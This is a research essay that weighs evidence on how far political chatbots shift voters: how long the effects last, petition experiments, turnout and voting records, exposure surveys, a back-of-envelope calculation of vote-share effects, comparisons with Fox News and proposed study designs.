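
A chatbot's effect on voters, confident or unsure, matters to an election only if it lasts until they vote. In follow-up surveys, roughly a third of the effect remained after about a month, and about a seventh after ten months. Chatbots can also get people to take actions such as signing a petition, but none of the experiments covered so far used official records to check whether a chatbot affected who voted.

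### Six weeks after talking to the chatbot

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,936 of their 2,306 American participants again about 41 days after the conversation. People who had talked to the Harris chatbot were about as likely to return as those who had talked to the Trump one. The researchers estimated that 34 per cent of the shift in candidate preference remained (margin of error 23 to 44 per cent). If the 370 people who did not return had all reverted to their original views, the figure would be 25 per cent.

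These estimates do not come from comparing the two groups again. The researchers instead used each participant's immediate change to predict that person's change six weeks later:

(follow-up − start) = *a* + *b* × (right after the conversation − start) + *c* × start

The number *b* is the estimated persistence. If, at the follow-up, people who had moved four points during the conversation were still one point from where they started, on average, *b* would be about 0.25. Lin and colleagues chose this method because it is more sensitive than comparing the two groups. In simulated experiments where part of the effect always lasted, it gave a significant result 85 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for the group comparison.

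But the method can also show persistence where there is none. Suppose a chatbot has no effect and nobody's opinion ever changes, but people place the slider a little too high or too low each time. A woman whose real position is 60 marks 55 at the start, 60 after the conversation and 60 at the follow-up. She appears to have moved five points and kept all five. Other people make their errors on the second or third answer, and across a large sample *b* would be about a half. Including the starting score in the equation barely changes this. The simulations left out this kind of error, so they could not have revealed the problem.

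Careless answers should be equally common in the two randomly assigned groups, so comparing the groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, 26 per cent of the original gap remained, or about three-quarters of a point on the 100-point scale. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but the follow-up could reliably detect only gaps of at least 1.3 points. A small lasting effect is plausible, but the American experiment doesn't establish one.

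The researchers' registered plan did not include the starting score. They report that results are "virtually identical" without it, but the published figure for candidate preference without it is 0.72, more than twice as high. That figure is probably a copying mistake, because the same number, with the same margin of error, appears in a different analysis just before it. For Harris supporters' likelihood of voting, leaving out the starting score raised the estimate from 0.39 to 0.55.

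At the follow-up, people who had talked to the Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the Trump chatbot, almost the same gap as right after the conversation. The two groups no longer differed in how likely they were to say they would vote for Trump. Each gap has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so chance could explain much of the difference between the Harris and Trump results.

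### Ten months after the conversation

Studies of policy opinions show a similar decline. In the large British persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. The share of the immediate effect that remained was 36 per cent in one round of conversations and 42 per cent in another.

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People discussed one of ten British policy issues with a language model or a human persuader, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the people the models and humans had tried to persuade.

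| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Margin of error of the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

These effects are measured against a group that had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, so they don't depend on the method that Lin and colleagues used. The AI's effect was still statistically significant at follow-up. The published estimate is that 14 per cent of it remained, with a margin of error spanning about 3 to 26 per cent. But the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and about a third of the original participants did not take part.

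Vargiu and Nai argue that the persistence found in the American experiment counts against the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential. The British results support the claim that the shifts were not volatile. The part that lasted may still be inconsequential, because a third of the average American shift of 1.4 points is about half a point. Each new conversation might reinforce the shift in regular users' opinions, but these follow-ups did not test that. We also don't know how long the larger Canadian and Polish shifts lasted, since the published follow-up covers only the Americans.

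Fading matters most when a campaign reaches voters weeks before an election. Adam Johnson, the designer in West Virginia, had his ballot in mind when he consulted ChatGPT. A shift has to last only a few minutes to affect the vote of someone who fills in a postal ballot during the conversation.

### Why an answer in a survey may not become a vote

Participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because each group gets a different hint. After six minutes of hearing the case for Harris or for Trump, a participant can guess which answer would please. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way. That is a good argument about the two points that lasted, but it doesn't show how much of the eleven points that disappeared was persuasion that wore off and how much was politeness.

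People may also move slightly on the preference scale without considering a different vote. A committed Trump supporter might grant that the chatbot had a point about drug prices and mark 96 instead of 100. Lin and colleagues asked people whom they would vote for, which deals with this problem better than the scale, but the answers are still only stated intentions.

Voters also meet opposing messages before election day, which could weaken any shift. The American follow-up tests this to some extent, since its six weeks fell in the middle of a presidential campaign, and any effect that remained had lasted through advertisements, news and family arguments. However, a party that used persuasive chatbots widely would presumably face rival chatbots built to answer them.

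### A petition with a real name on it

Researchers can get closer to measuring behaviour by asking people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in Britain, with 8,000 responses in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. They assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition, tree protection and a voting system that would match seats in parliament to votes.

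Most participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to get them to sign a petition without revealing that aim. The comparison group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. Afterwards, participants could open a separate page and sign by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

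The persuasive chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also led participants to give the organisation an average of 8 pence more from their bonus, and made them 11.3 points more likely to keep a donation with it when offered another charity. These are large effects for a short conversation, and they are strong evidence that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say.

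More surprisingly, the signatures do not seem to have come from changing people's minds. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of language model and type of instruction, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between how much each version raised support for the petitions and how much it increased signatures was only 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

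This correlation compares versions of a chatbot, not individual people, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The data therefore support the researchers' wording, "no evidence of a correlation", but not the stronger claim that there is no correlation.

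The results on information are stronger evidence that a larger change in attitudes does not necessarily lead more people to act. In the first experiment, chatbots told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots given other persuasive instructions. But the fact-based chatbots raised signing by about 12 points, and the others by about 13. In the second experiment, the same fact-based strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at gaining signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. The chatbot that gained the most signatures could use all the strategies, including asking people to plan when and how they would act, and it raised signing by 23.7 points.

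The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already supported it. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. A chatbot may get a sympathiser to act without changing their opinion, and a study that measures only attitudes would miss that effect.

Studies that measure only attitudes could therefore overestimate or underestimate a chatbot's influence on behaviour, and they could be wrong about how chatbots rank on that influence. Larger samples will not fix this. The Canadian, Polish and British experiments showed that chatbots change opinions more when they use facts, but a campaign that wanted its supporters to turn out might do better with a different approach.

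Voting involves both turning out, which takes effort, as signing a petition does, and choosing a candidate. Once a voter has a ballot, marking one name takes no more effort than marking another, so the choice may follow preference more closely. If so, the petition results are better evidence about turnout than about vote choice. Lin and colleagues found a similar division in their American experiment, where the chatbots changed candidate preferences mainly among opponents and raised the stated likelihood of voting mainly among supporters.

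### Why a signature is not a vote

The participants who signed were being paid for their time and were asked to sign straight after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the actions as relatively undemanding and say it may be difficult to get people to engage like this outside a paid survey. Voting can take more effort, since a voter may have to register, remember the date and travel to a polling station long after the conversation.

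Signing a petition also requires less commitment to a side than voting does. Someone can sign one petition to protect trees and another to oppose facial recognition, whereas a vote for one candidate rules out the others. The participants were not offered rival petitions, and they could sign without abandoning a party they had supported for decades.

Persuading people to take even a small action once may not change what they do later. In their comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers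 say AI's persuasiveness may differ for higher-stakes decisions, such as choosing a candidate.

### What voting records can show

None of these experiments matched participants to official voting records. Lin and colleagues relied on participants' own answers, and the BallotBot study relied on what Californians reported about their votes. Lin and colleagues also told participants before election day that the chatbots had been instructed to persuade them, to avoid influencing the election result. Even if they had checked voting records, they would have measured the effect of a conversation followed by a disclosure that a real campaign would be unlikely to make.

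Official records could show whether participants voted. American election offices keep lists of who voted, and in Britain polling staff mark off voters' names on a register. Researchers can match these records to their participants by name and address, which identifies people who say they voted but didn't. Some matches fail, for example when people have moved or have a common name.

Official voting records show who received or returned a ballot, but not whom they voted for. The secret ballot prevents anyone from connecting a marked ballot to the person who cast it.

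Detecting an effect on turnout would also take many participants. The American experiment included 1,063 Democrats, about half of whom talked to each chatbot. If 80 per cent of them would have voted anyway, a simple comparison of voting records could reliably have detected only a difference of about seven points or more. Knowing who had voted in earlier elections would make the comparison more precise.

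Researchers could study vote choice without breaking ballot secrecy by offering a chatbot to voters in randomly chosen precincts (the small districts in which American officials count votes) and comparing the published results with those of other precincts. With a partisan chatbot, this would mean deliberately trying to change a real election, which Lin and colleagues took care to avoid. The effect would also be hard to detect. If one voter in twenty used the chatbot and it raised a candidate's share among them by two percentage points, the candidate's share in the precinct would rise by a tenth of a point.

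## How large could the effect on an election be?

To change an election result, a chatbot's political bias has to reach many voters and sway some of them. Estimates of the share of American adults who use AI for election information range from 8 to 40 per cent, so estimates of the effect on votes also vary fivefold. Under assumptions that mostly favour a larger effect, the bias would shift vote share by between 0.05 and 0.25 percentage points.

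### How many people ask a chatbot about an election?

The lowest figure, 8 per cent, is also the best documented. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that this share of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026. About half of adults use chatbots for something, so most chatbot users had not asked about the midterms.

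*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports how the 427 survey respondents who did so used them. Three-quarters looked up candidates' positions, and 71 per cent checked something they had heard elsewhere. Forty per cent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, and the same share wanted practical information, such as where to vote. Since these users are 8 per cent of adults, about 3 per cent of all adults wanted suggestions about choosing a candidate. Political bias can affect such suggestions more than it can affect practical information like a polling station's address.

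Tameez writes that 8 to 40 per cent of adults "have used AI for election-related information", "depending on how you ask". The higher figure comes from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Pew asked about people's use of chatbots at the time for one set of elections, while Tameez's description could include past elections and other AI tools. If the 40 per cent survey asked a question that broad, the wording would explain much of the gap, though the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people.

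Other surveys show how much the wording of a question can affect the result. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 2 per cent of adults got news from chatbots often, 7 per cent sometimes and 16 per cent rarely. The total is therefore 2, 9 or 25 per cent, depending on which answers are counted. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked a yes-or-no question in February 2026, only 13 per cent of adults said they ever got news this way. Chatbot use had probably grown since the earlier survey, so some people who would choose "rarely" evidently say no when that option is missing.

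Broad questions about politics also produce high figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 per cent of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 per cent did so at least occasionally. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15 per cent of voters planned to seek information from chatbots for the midterms, though some of them may not do so.

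The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults about Britain's 2024 general election and found that 32 per cent of chatbot users had sought information directly relevant to their electoral choice. That was equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters, which is the relevant figure for estimating an effect on the whole electorate.

Pew finished interviewing 16 days before the midterm vote on 3 November, so its 8 per cent figure excludes anyone who first consulted a chatbot in the final fortnight. It also covers all adults, many of whom don't vote in midterms. People who look up candidates are presumably more likely to vote, which would make exposure higher among voters than among all adults. But 11 per cent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 per cent of older adults, and younger Americans vote less, which would make exposure among voters lower.

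None of these questions fully covers people who read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of American adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, up from the 65 per cent that Tameez cites from a 2025 Pew survey. Those figures cover searches on every subject, and some people scroll past the summary. But survey respondents can't report AI text they don't notice, and *voters are using ai to fact check* argues that AI increasingly shapes what voters read through "AI outputs they don't know are AI outputs".

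### A rough calculation

The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

Change in vote share = exposure × shift × persistence

Exposure is the share of voters who discuss the election with a chatbot. This estimate uses a shift of two percentage points in stated votes, roughly what Harris gained from a chatbot instructed to win votes for her. For persistence, it uses one third, the share of the shift that seemed to remain about six weeks later.

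If 10 per cent of a million voters each had one conversation with a biased chatbot, there would be 100,000 conversations. A two-point shift among those voters would give the favoured candidate 2,000 extra votes. If a third of that effect lasted until election day, the candidate would gain about 667 votes, or 0.07 per cent of the million.

| Exposure | Gain if a third of the shift lasts | Gain if all of it lasts |
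|---|---|---|
| 8% (Pew, 2026) | 0.05 points | 0.16 points |
| 10% | 0.07 points | 0.20 points |
| 13% (Britain, 2024) | 0.09 points | 0.26 points |
| 40% (highest American figure) | 0.27 points | 0.80 points |

The last column applies to people who fill in a postal ballot while using the chatbot. If every vote gained came from the opponent, the gap between the two candidates would change by twice the amounts shown.

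By far the most important assumption is that an ordinary chatbot moves voters as much as one that researchers instructed to argue for a candidate. A chatbot's default lean might move voters a tenth as much. At 10 per cent exposure, the gain would then be 0.007 percentage points, or about 67 votes in a million.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots change opinions even when they are not told to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. The researchers told participants to treat the model as a discussion partner. Of those who discussed American politics, 44 per cent said the conversation had changed their views, and individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers call these changes modest compared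 with those produced by chatbots instructed to persuade.

The 0.94 can't replace the two points in the calculation. It counts movement in either direction, so if one person moves up a point and another moves down a point, the average is one point even though their combined support for the policy hasn't changed. It also includes the small changes people make whenever they answer a question twice, and it measures views on policies rather than candidates.

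The calculation also assumes that people who ask chatbots about elections respond like people who take paid surveys, vote at the same rate as everyone else, and vote the way they say they will. It assumes that each of them has one conversation, that every chatbot leans the same way, and that without the chatbot, nothing would have influenced them.

### What if unsure voters move twice as far?

Suppose that a quarter of chatbot users have little political self-confidence and move by four points, while the rest still move by two. The average shift is then 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5 points, which raises the gain at 10 per cent exposure from 0.07 to 0.08 points. If all users move by two points instead, increasing exposure from 10 to 40 per cent raises the gain from 0.07 to 0.27 points.

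Even the small increase is partly an artefact of how the example adds up the effects. The two points from the American experiment are already an average over everyone who took part, including people who doubted their political judgement. If those people made up a quarter of participants and moved twice as far as the rest, they moved by 3.2 points and the rest by 1.6, which still averages two. A difference in susceptibility would change who moves, but it would add votes only if unsure people were more common among real chatbot users than among participants. If half of users lacked confidence, the average would rise to 2.4 points.

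Unsure voters could equally be less common among people who ask chatbots about elections. According to Stanford Impact Labs, people with limited political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides. Limited knowledge is not the same as low confidence, but if unsure voters were also half as likely as others to ask a chatbot, their greater susceptibility would not lead to more changed votes per person.

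### What would the voter have read instead?

The calculation treats a voter without a chatbot as one who hears nothing. A fairer version would subtract the influence of whatever source the chatbot replaced:

Net shift = shift from the chatbot − shift from the source it replaced

If a chatbot moves a voter two points towards the Democrats, and the website she would otherwise have read would have moved her 1.5 points the same way, the chatbot has added half a point. At 10 per cent exposure, this reduces the Democrats' gain from 0.07 points to under 0.02. But if the website would have moved her one point towards the Republicans, the net shift is three points and the gain rises to 0.10. Replacing other sources therefore shrinks the effect only when chatbots lean the same way as those sources.

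The British trial comes closest to measuring the effect on an election. Opinions on policy, though not voting intentions, shifted about as much among people who used a search engine as among those who used a chatbot.

Voters don't normally use a campaign's chatbot in place of a search engine, so more of its effect is additional than with a general-purpose chatbot. It might still replace a volunteer's phone call or an advertisement, so its net effect is what remains after subtracting what the same money would have achieved if spent on calls or advertisements.

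### Do the leans cancel out?

Chatbots with opposite leans cancel each other out only if they reach equal numbers of people, and their reach differs greatly. In Pew's February survey, 44 per cent of adults said they used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 17 per cent Copilot, 14 per cent Meta AI, 8 per cent Grok and 6 per cent Claude. If 15 per cent of ChatGPT users and the same share of Grok users asked about an election, ChatGPT would reach 6.6 per cent of adults and Grok 1.2 per cent. If the two leaned equally far in opposite directions, Grok would offset less than a fifth of ChatGPT's effect.

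Chatbots from different companies may also push voters in the same direction. Hewitt and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and found no significant overall differences in how they changed people's opinions. If that held for candidates, competition between companies would do little to offset the chatbots' influence. But in the audits in Japan and Germany, models steered similar voters to different parties, and Hewitt and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference between the six models.

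The effects of personalised answers should cancel out more completely. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards each user's own party, so the effects on Democrats and Republicans would roughly offset each other if both groups used it equally. Such answers could still affect behaviour. Batista, the Johns Hopkins researcher, told NPR that a chatbot might reinforce the way someone already leans, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

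The calculation ignores turnout, which may rise if supporters become more confident. Suppose 10 per cent of the electorate uses a chatbot, half of those users favour candidate A, and the conversation raises turnout by two percentage points among A's supporters only. A would gain one vote per thousand eligible voters, more than the 0.67 votes per thousand voters in the persuasion estimate at the same exposure. The gain disappears if the chatbot encourages both sides equally.

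Repeated use could also make the effect larger. If later conversations kept the first shift from fading, the share that persists would be closer to all of it than to a third.

### Close races and obscure ones

A gain of 0.07 points is too small to matter in most elections. In a race with a million voters, it changes the gap between two candidates by at most about 1,300 votes. But George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. Even the lowest estimate in the table would have been more than enough to change that result.

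*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* argues that AI-generated information "could be decisive" in close midterm races. That is true, but in a race as close as Florida's, dozens of other influences could also be decisive, such as rain in one county or a confusing ballot paper.

Chatbots stand out because one product can carry the same political lean into every contest on the same day. A persuasive canvasser affects a few streets, and a local newspaper a few districts. Rain can reduce turnout in one party's strongholds in one state and in the other party's strongholds elsewhere. A shared lean would favour one side in all the close races at once, so it could shift control of a legislature even if it decided only two or three seats.

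Voters may also rely on chatbots most in the races they know least about. Several told NPR that they used them for down-ballot races, which get little news coverage. If a chatbot's lean moved voters by ten points in such a race, 10 per cent of voters were exposed, and a third of the shift remained, the favoured candidate would gain 0.33 points. The ten points are a guess, prompted by the large shifts in the experiment on legalising psychedelics. Voters also hear fewer rival messages that could undo the shift in a race for county auditor, though many ballots name the candidates' parties.

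### Reach or persuasiveness?

In their 2025 framework for assessing the risk AI poses to democratic societies, Chen, Kalla and colleagues argued that the risk depends both on how persuasive the models are, which is often the main concern, and on whether campaigns can get voters to receive the message. They estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people into the conversation, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning.

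Chatbots were therefore cheaper per persuaded voter, but conventional methods were much easier to expand. A campaign could reach millions of people within days by buying television time, but it had no comparable way to get millions to chat with its software. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet offer substantially more potential for mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change if models improved or if it became easier to get voters to use them.

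The 2025 experiments found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the advertisements. In the first of two experiments, chatbots raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, they moved 14 per cent of participants, compared with an estimated 6 per cent for an advertisement.

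The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank, so the researchers used an adjusted result from their earlier study instead. The treatments also differed in length. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Everyone in these experiments was paid to take part, so the results apply only to the part of the framework about people who have already received the message.

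In the calculation, doubling either exposure or persuasiveness doubles the result, so exposure matters more only if it varies more. That seems to be true when comparing models. In the immigration experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was about a fifth more persuasive than Grok 4, while the highest estimate of exposure is five times the lowest. It is less clear when comparing elections, since stated votes moved three to four times as far in Canada and Poland as in the American presidential race.

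### Minimal effects, or growing ones?

Research on campaigns gives good reason to expect a very small effect. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on campaign contact such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. They concluded that the best estimate of its effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Effects appeared when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, but they faded. Most chatbot experiments have also measured their main results immediately.

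The same forces would limit a chatbot's influence. By the time of a general election, most voters have a party, know the main candidates and hear from both campaigns. And 63 per cent of the adults in Verasight's survey were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for in the midterms.

The analogy with campaign contact is imperfect, though. A canvasser interrupts people who know which side sent him, whereas a chatbot user chooses when to ask and may regard the answer as neutral. An average effect of zero also doesn't rule out effects of the size in the table. The calculation is based on a third of a two-point shift lasting, which is two-thirds of a point among users. Most single field experiments would be too small to detect a change of that size.

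People who expect larger effects point to how quickly use is growing. The share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 23 per cent in early 2024 to 34 per cent a year later. In February 2026, 44 per cent said they currently used it, which is, if anything, a stricter measure than ever having used it. Growth in the number of users may slow, because two-thirds of adults who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. But exposure to chatbots' answers about candidates could still triple without any new users, if more existing users begin asking about them.

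Campaigns may also find ways to reach more voters. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. In their British experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for different groups of human persuaders. The AI lost its advantage over elite debaters coached by the researchers when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. A campaign with software like this would no longer need a trained volunteer for every conversation.

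Rival campaigns could buy the same software, which would roughly restore the balance between them. Chen and colleagues worry more about a malicious actor gaining control of a system that voters already trust for advice. The two-point shift would be a fairer assumption in that case than for a chatbot's default lean, and the system would already have users. Tampering with a popular chatbot would also be conspicuous, because journalists and researchers regularly test the main ones and users post odd answers online.

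### Lessons from the spread of Fox News

In a 2007 study, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated how one slanted news source affected real votes. Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies added the conservative channel Fox News in about a fifth of American towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared changes in the presidential vote across 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without. They estimated that Fox News raised the Republican share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where it was available.

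The comparison works only if towns with the channel would otherwise have changed in the same way as towns without it. It could mislead if cable companies added Fox News first where voters were already moving towards the Republicans. DellaVigna and Kaplan argued that, once they accounted for differences such as demographics and the local cable system, the timing of the channel's arrival was close to random.

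To estimate how strongly a channel influences its viewers, researchers need to know how many people began watching as well as how much the town's vote changed. Suppose the channel's arrival gains Republicans five votes per thousand, and half of voters would have chosen them anyway. If 50 people per thousand began watching because the channel arrived, 25 of them were available to persuade, and five of 25 is 20 per cent. If 150 people began watching, it is five of 75, or about 7 per cent. Even with good election data, DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimates ranged from 3 to 28 per cent of viewers, depending on how they measured the audience.

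In a 2017 study, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu measured the effect of Fox News on voting using its channel number, which varied from place to place for reasons that had little to do with politics. Channels with low numbers attract more viewers. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that an extra two and a half minutes of viewing a week due to channel position raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points.

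These results show that a slanted source can change votes in real elections, but they don't provide an estimate for chatbots. Fox News broadcast one editorial line to regular viewers for years, while most chatbot users ask about an election occasionally and get different answers. Researchers would also struggle to copy the method, because the main chatbots did not arrive town by town, as Fox News did. The closest equivalent to channel position may be which assistant comes installed on a phone, but people who buy different phones also differ in income and age. The 0.07-point effect in the calculation would also be hard to detect, since it is a sixth to a tenth of what DellaVigna and Kaplan found with more than 9,000 towns.

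### Designs for chatbots

An encouragement experiment would compare chatbots with the sources voters would otherwise use. Researchers would invite a random half of a large group of voters to prepare for the election with a chatbot, leave the other half to their usual habits, and compare how everyone in each half voted. If the invitation raised chatbot use by 20 percentage points and voting for a candidate by 0.4 percentage points, the people it led to use a chatbot would have become, on average, two percentage points more likely to vote for that candidate (0.4 ÷ 0.2).

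That division assumes the invitation affects votes only through the chatbot, although it might also remind people that an election is coming. The result applies only to people who respond to invitations. A simple comparison would also need about 490,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points. If preferences recorded beforehand predicted 90 per cent of the variation in votes, about 49,000 would be enough.

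Researchers could also recruit a panel of volunteers who share their ordinary political conversations with chatbots and report their preferences every few weeks. The Princeton team's browser extension shows that researchers can collect answers from real accounts with users' permission, though that project sent its own questions. With a panel, researchers could see whether those preferences changed after slanted answers. But someone warming to a candidate will ask friendlier questions about her and get friendlier answers, so the change of mind may come before the slant. People who know that researchers will read their chats may also avoid discussing politics.

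Natural experiments use events that cut off or alter a chatbot for reasons unrelated to the election:

| Event | Useful comparison | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Voters who decided during it and voters who decided just before or after | It lasts hours, and users can switch to another chatbot |
| Ban | The affected country and its neighbours | Countries differ in much else, and users can evade the block |
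| Staged release | People who have a new feature and people still waiting | Early users often pay for the product or follow technology closely |
| Model update | Preferences before and after the change | Campaign news arrives in the same week |

Italy's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, but a ban could help measure the effect on an election only if it coincided with a campaign. Model updates are far more common, and a new version can be noticeably more persuasive than the last. When everyone gets the update on the same day, though, no group remains on the old version for comparison.

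A staged release would avoid this flaw if the company chose at random which users got the new version first. Companies already have much of the data such a study needs, including which model answered each user, whether memory was on, which web pages the model consulted and how often the user asked about politics. Outside researchers have to reconstruct this from surveys, volunteers' accounts and their own test questions.

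Companies don't normally know how their users voted. To find out whether a model affected votes, a company could give random groups of users different versions of it during a campaign, then let independent researchers survey users who agreed to take part after election day. With millions of users, the company could assemble a larger sample than any university could afford. But it would also be experimenting on voters during an election, and creating records that link people's political questions to their reported votes. Those records would be valuable to campaigns.
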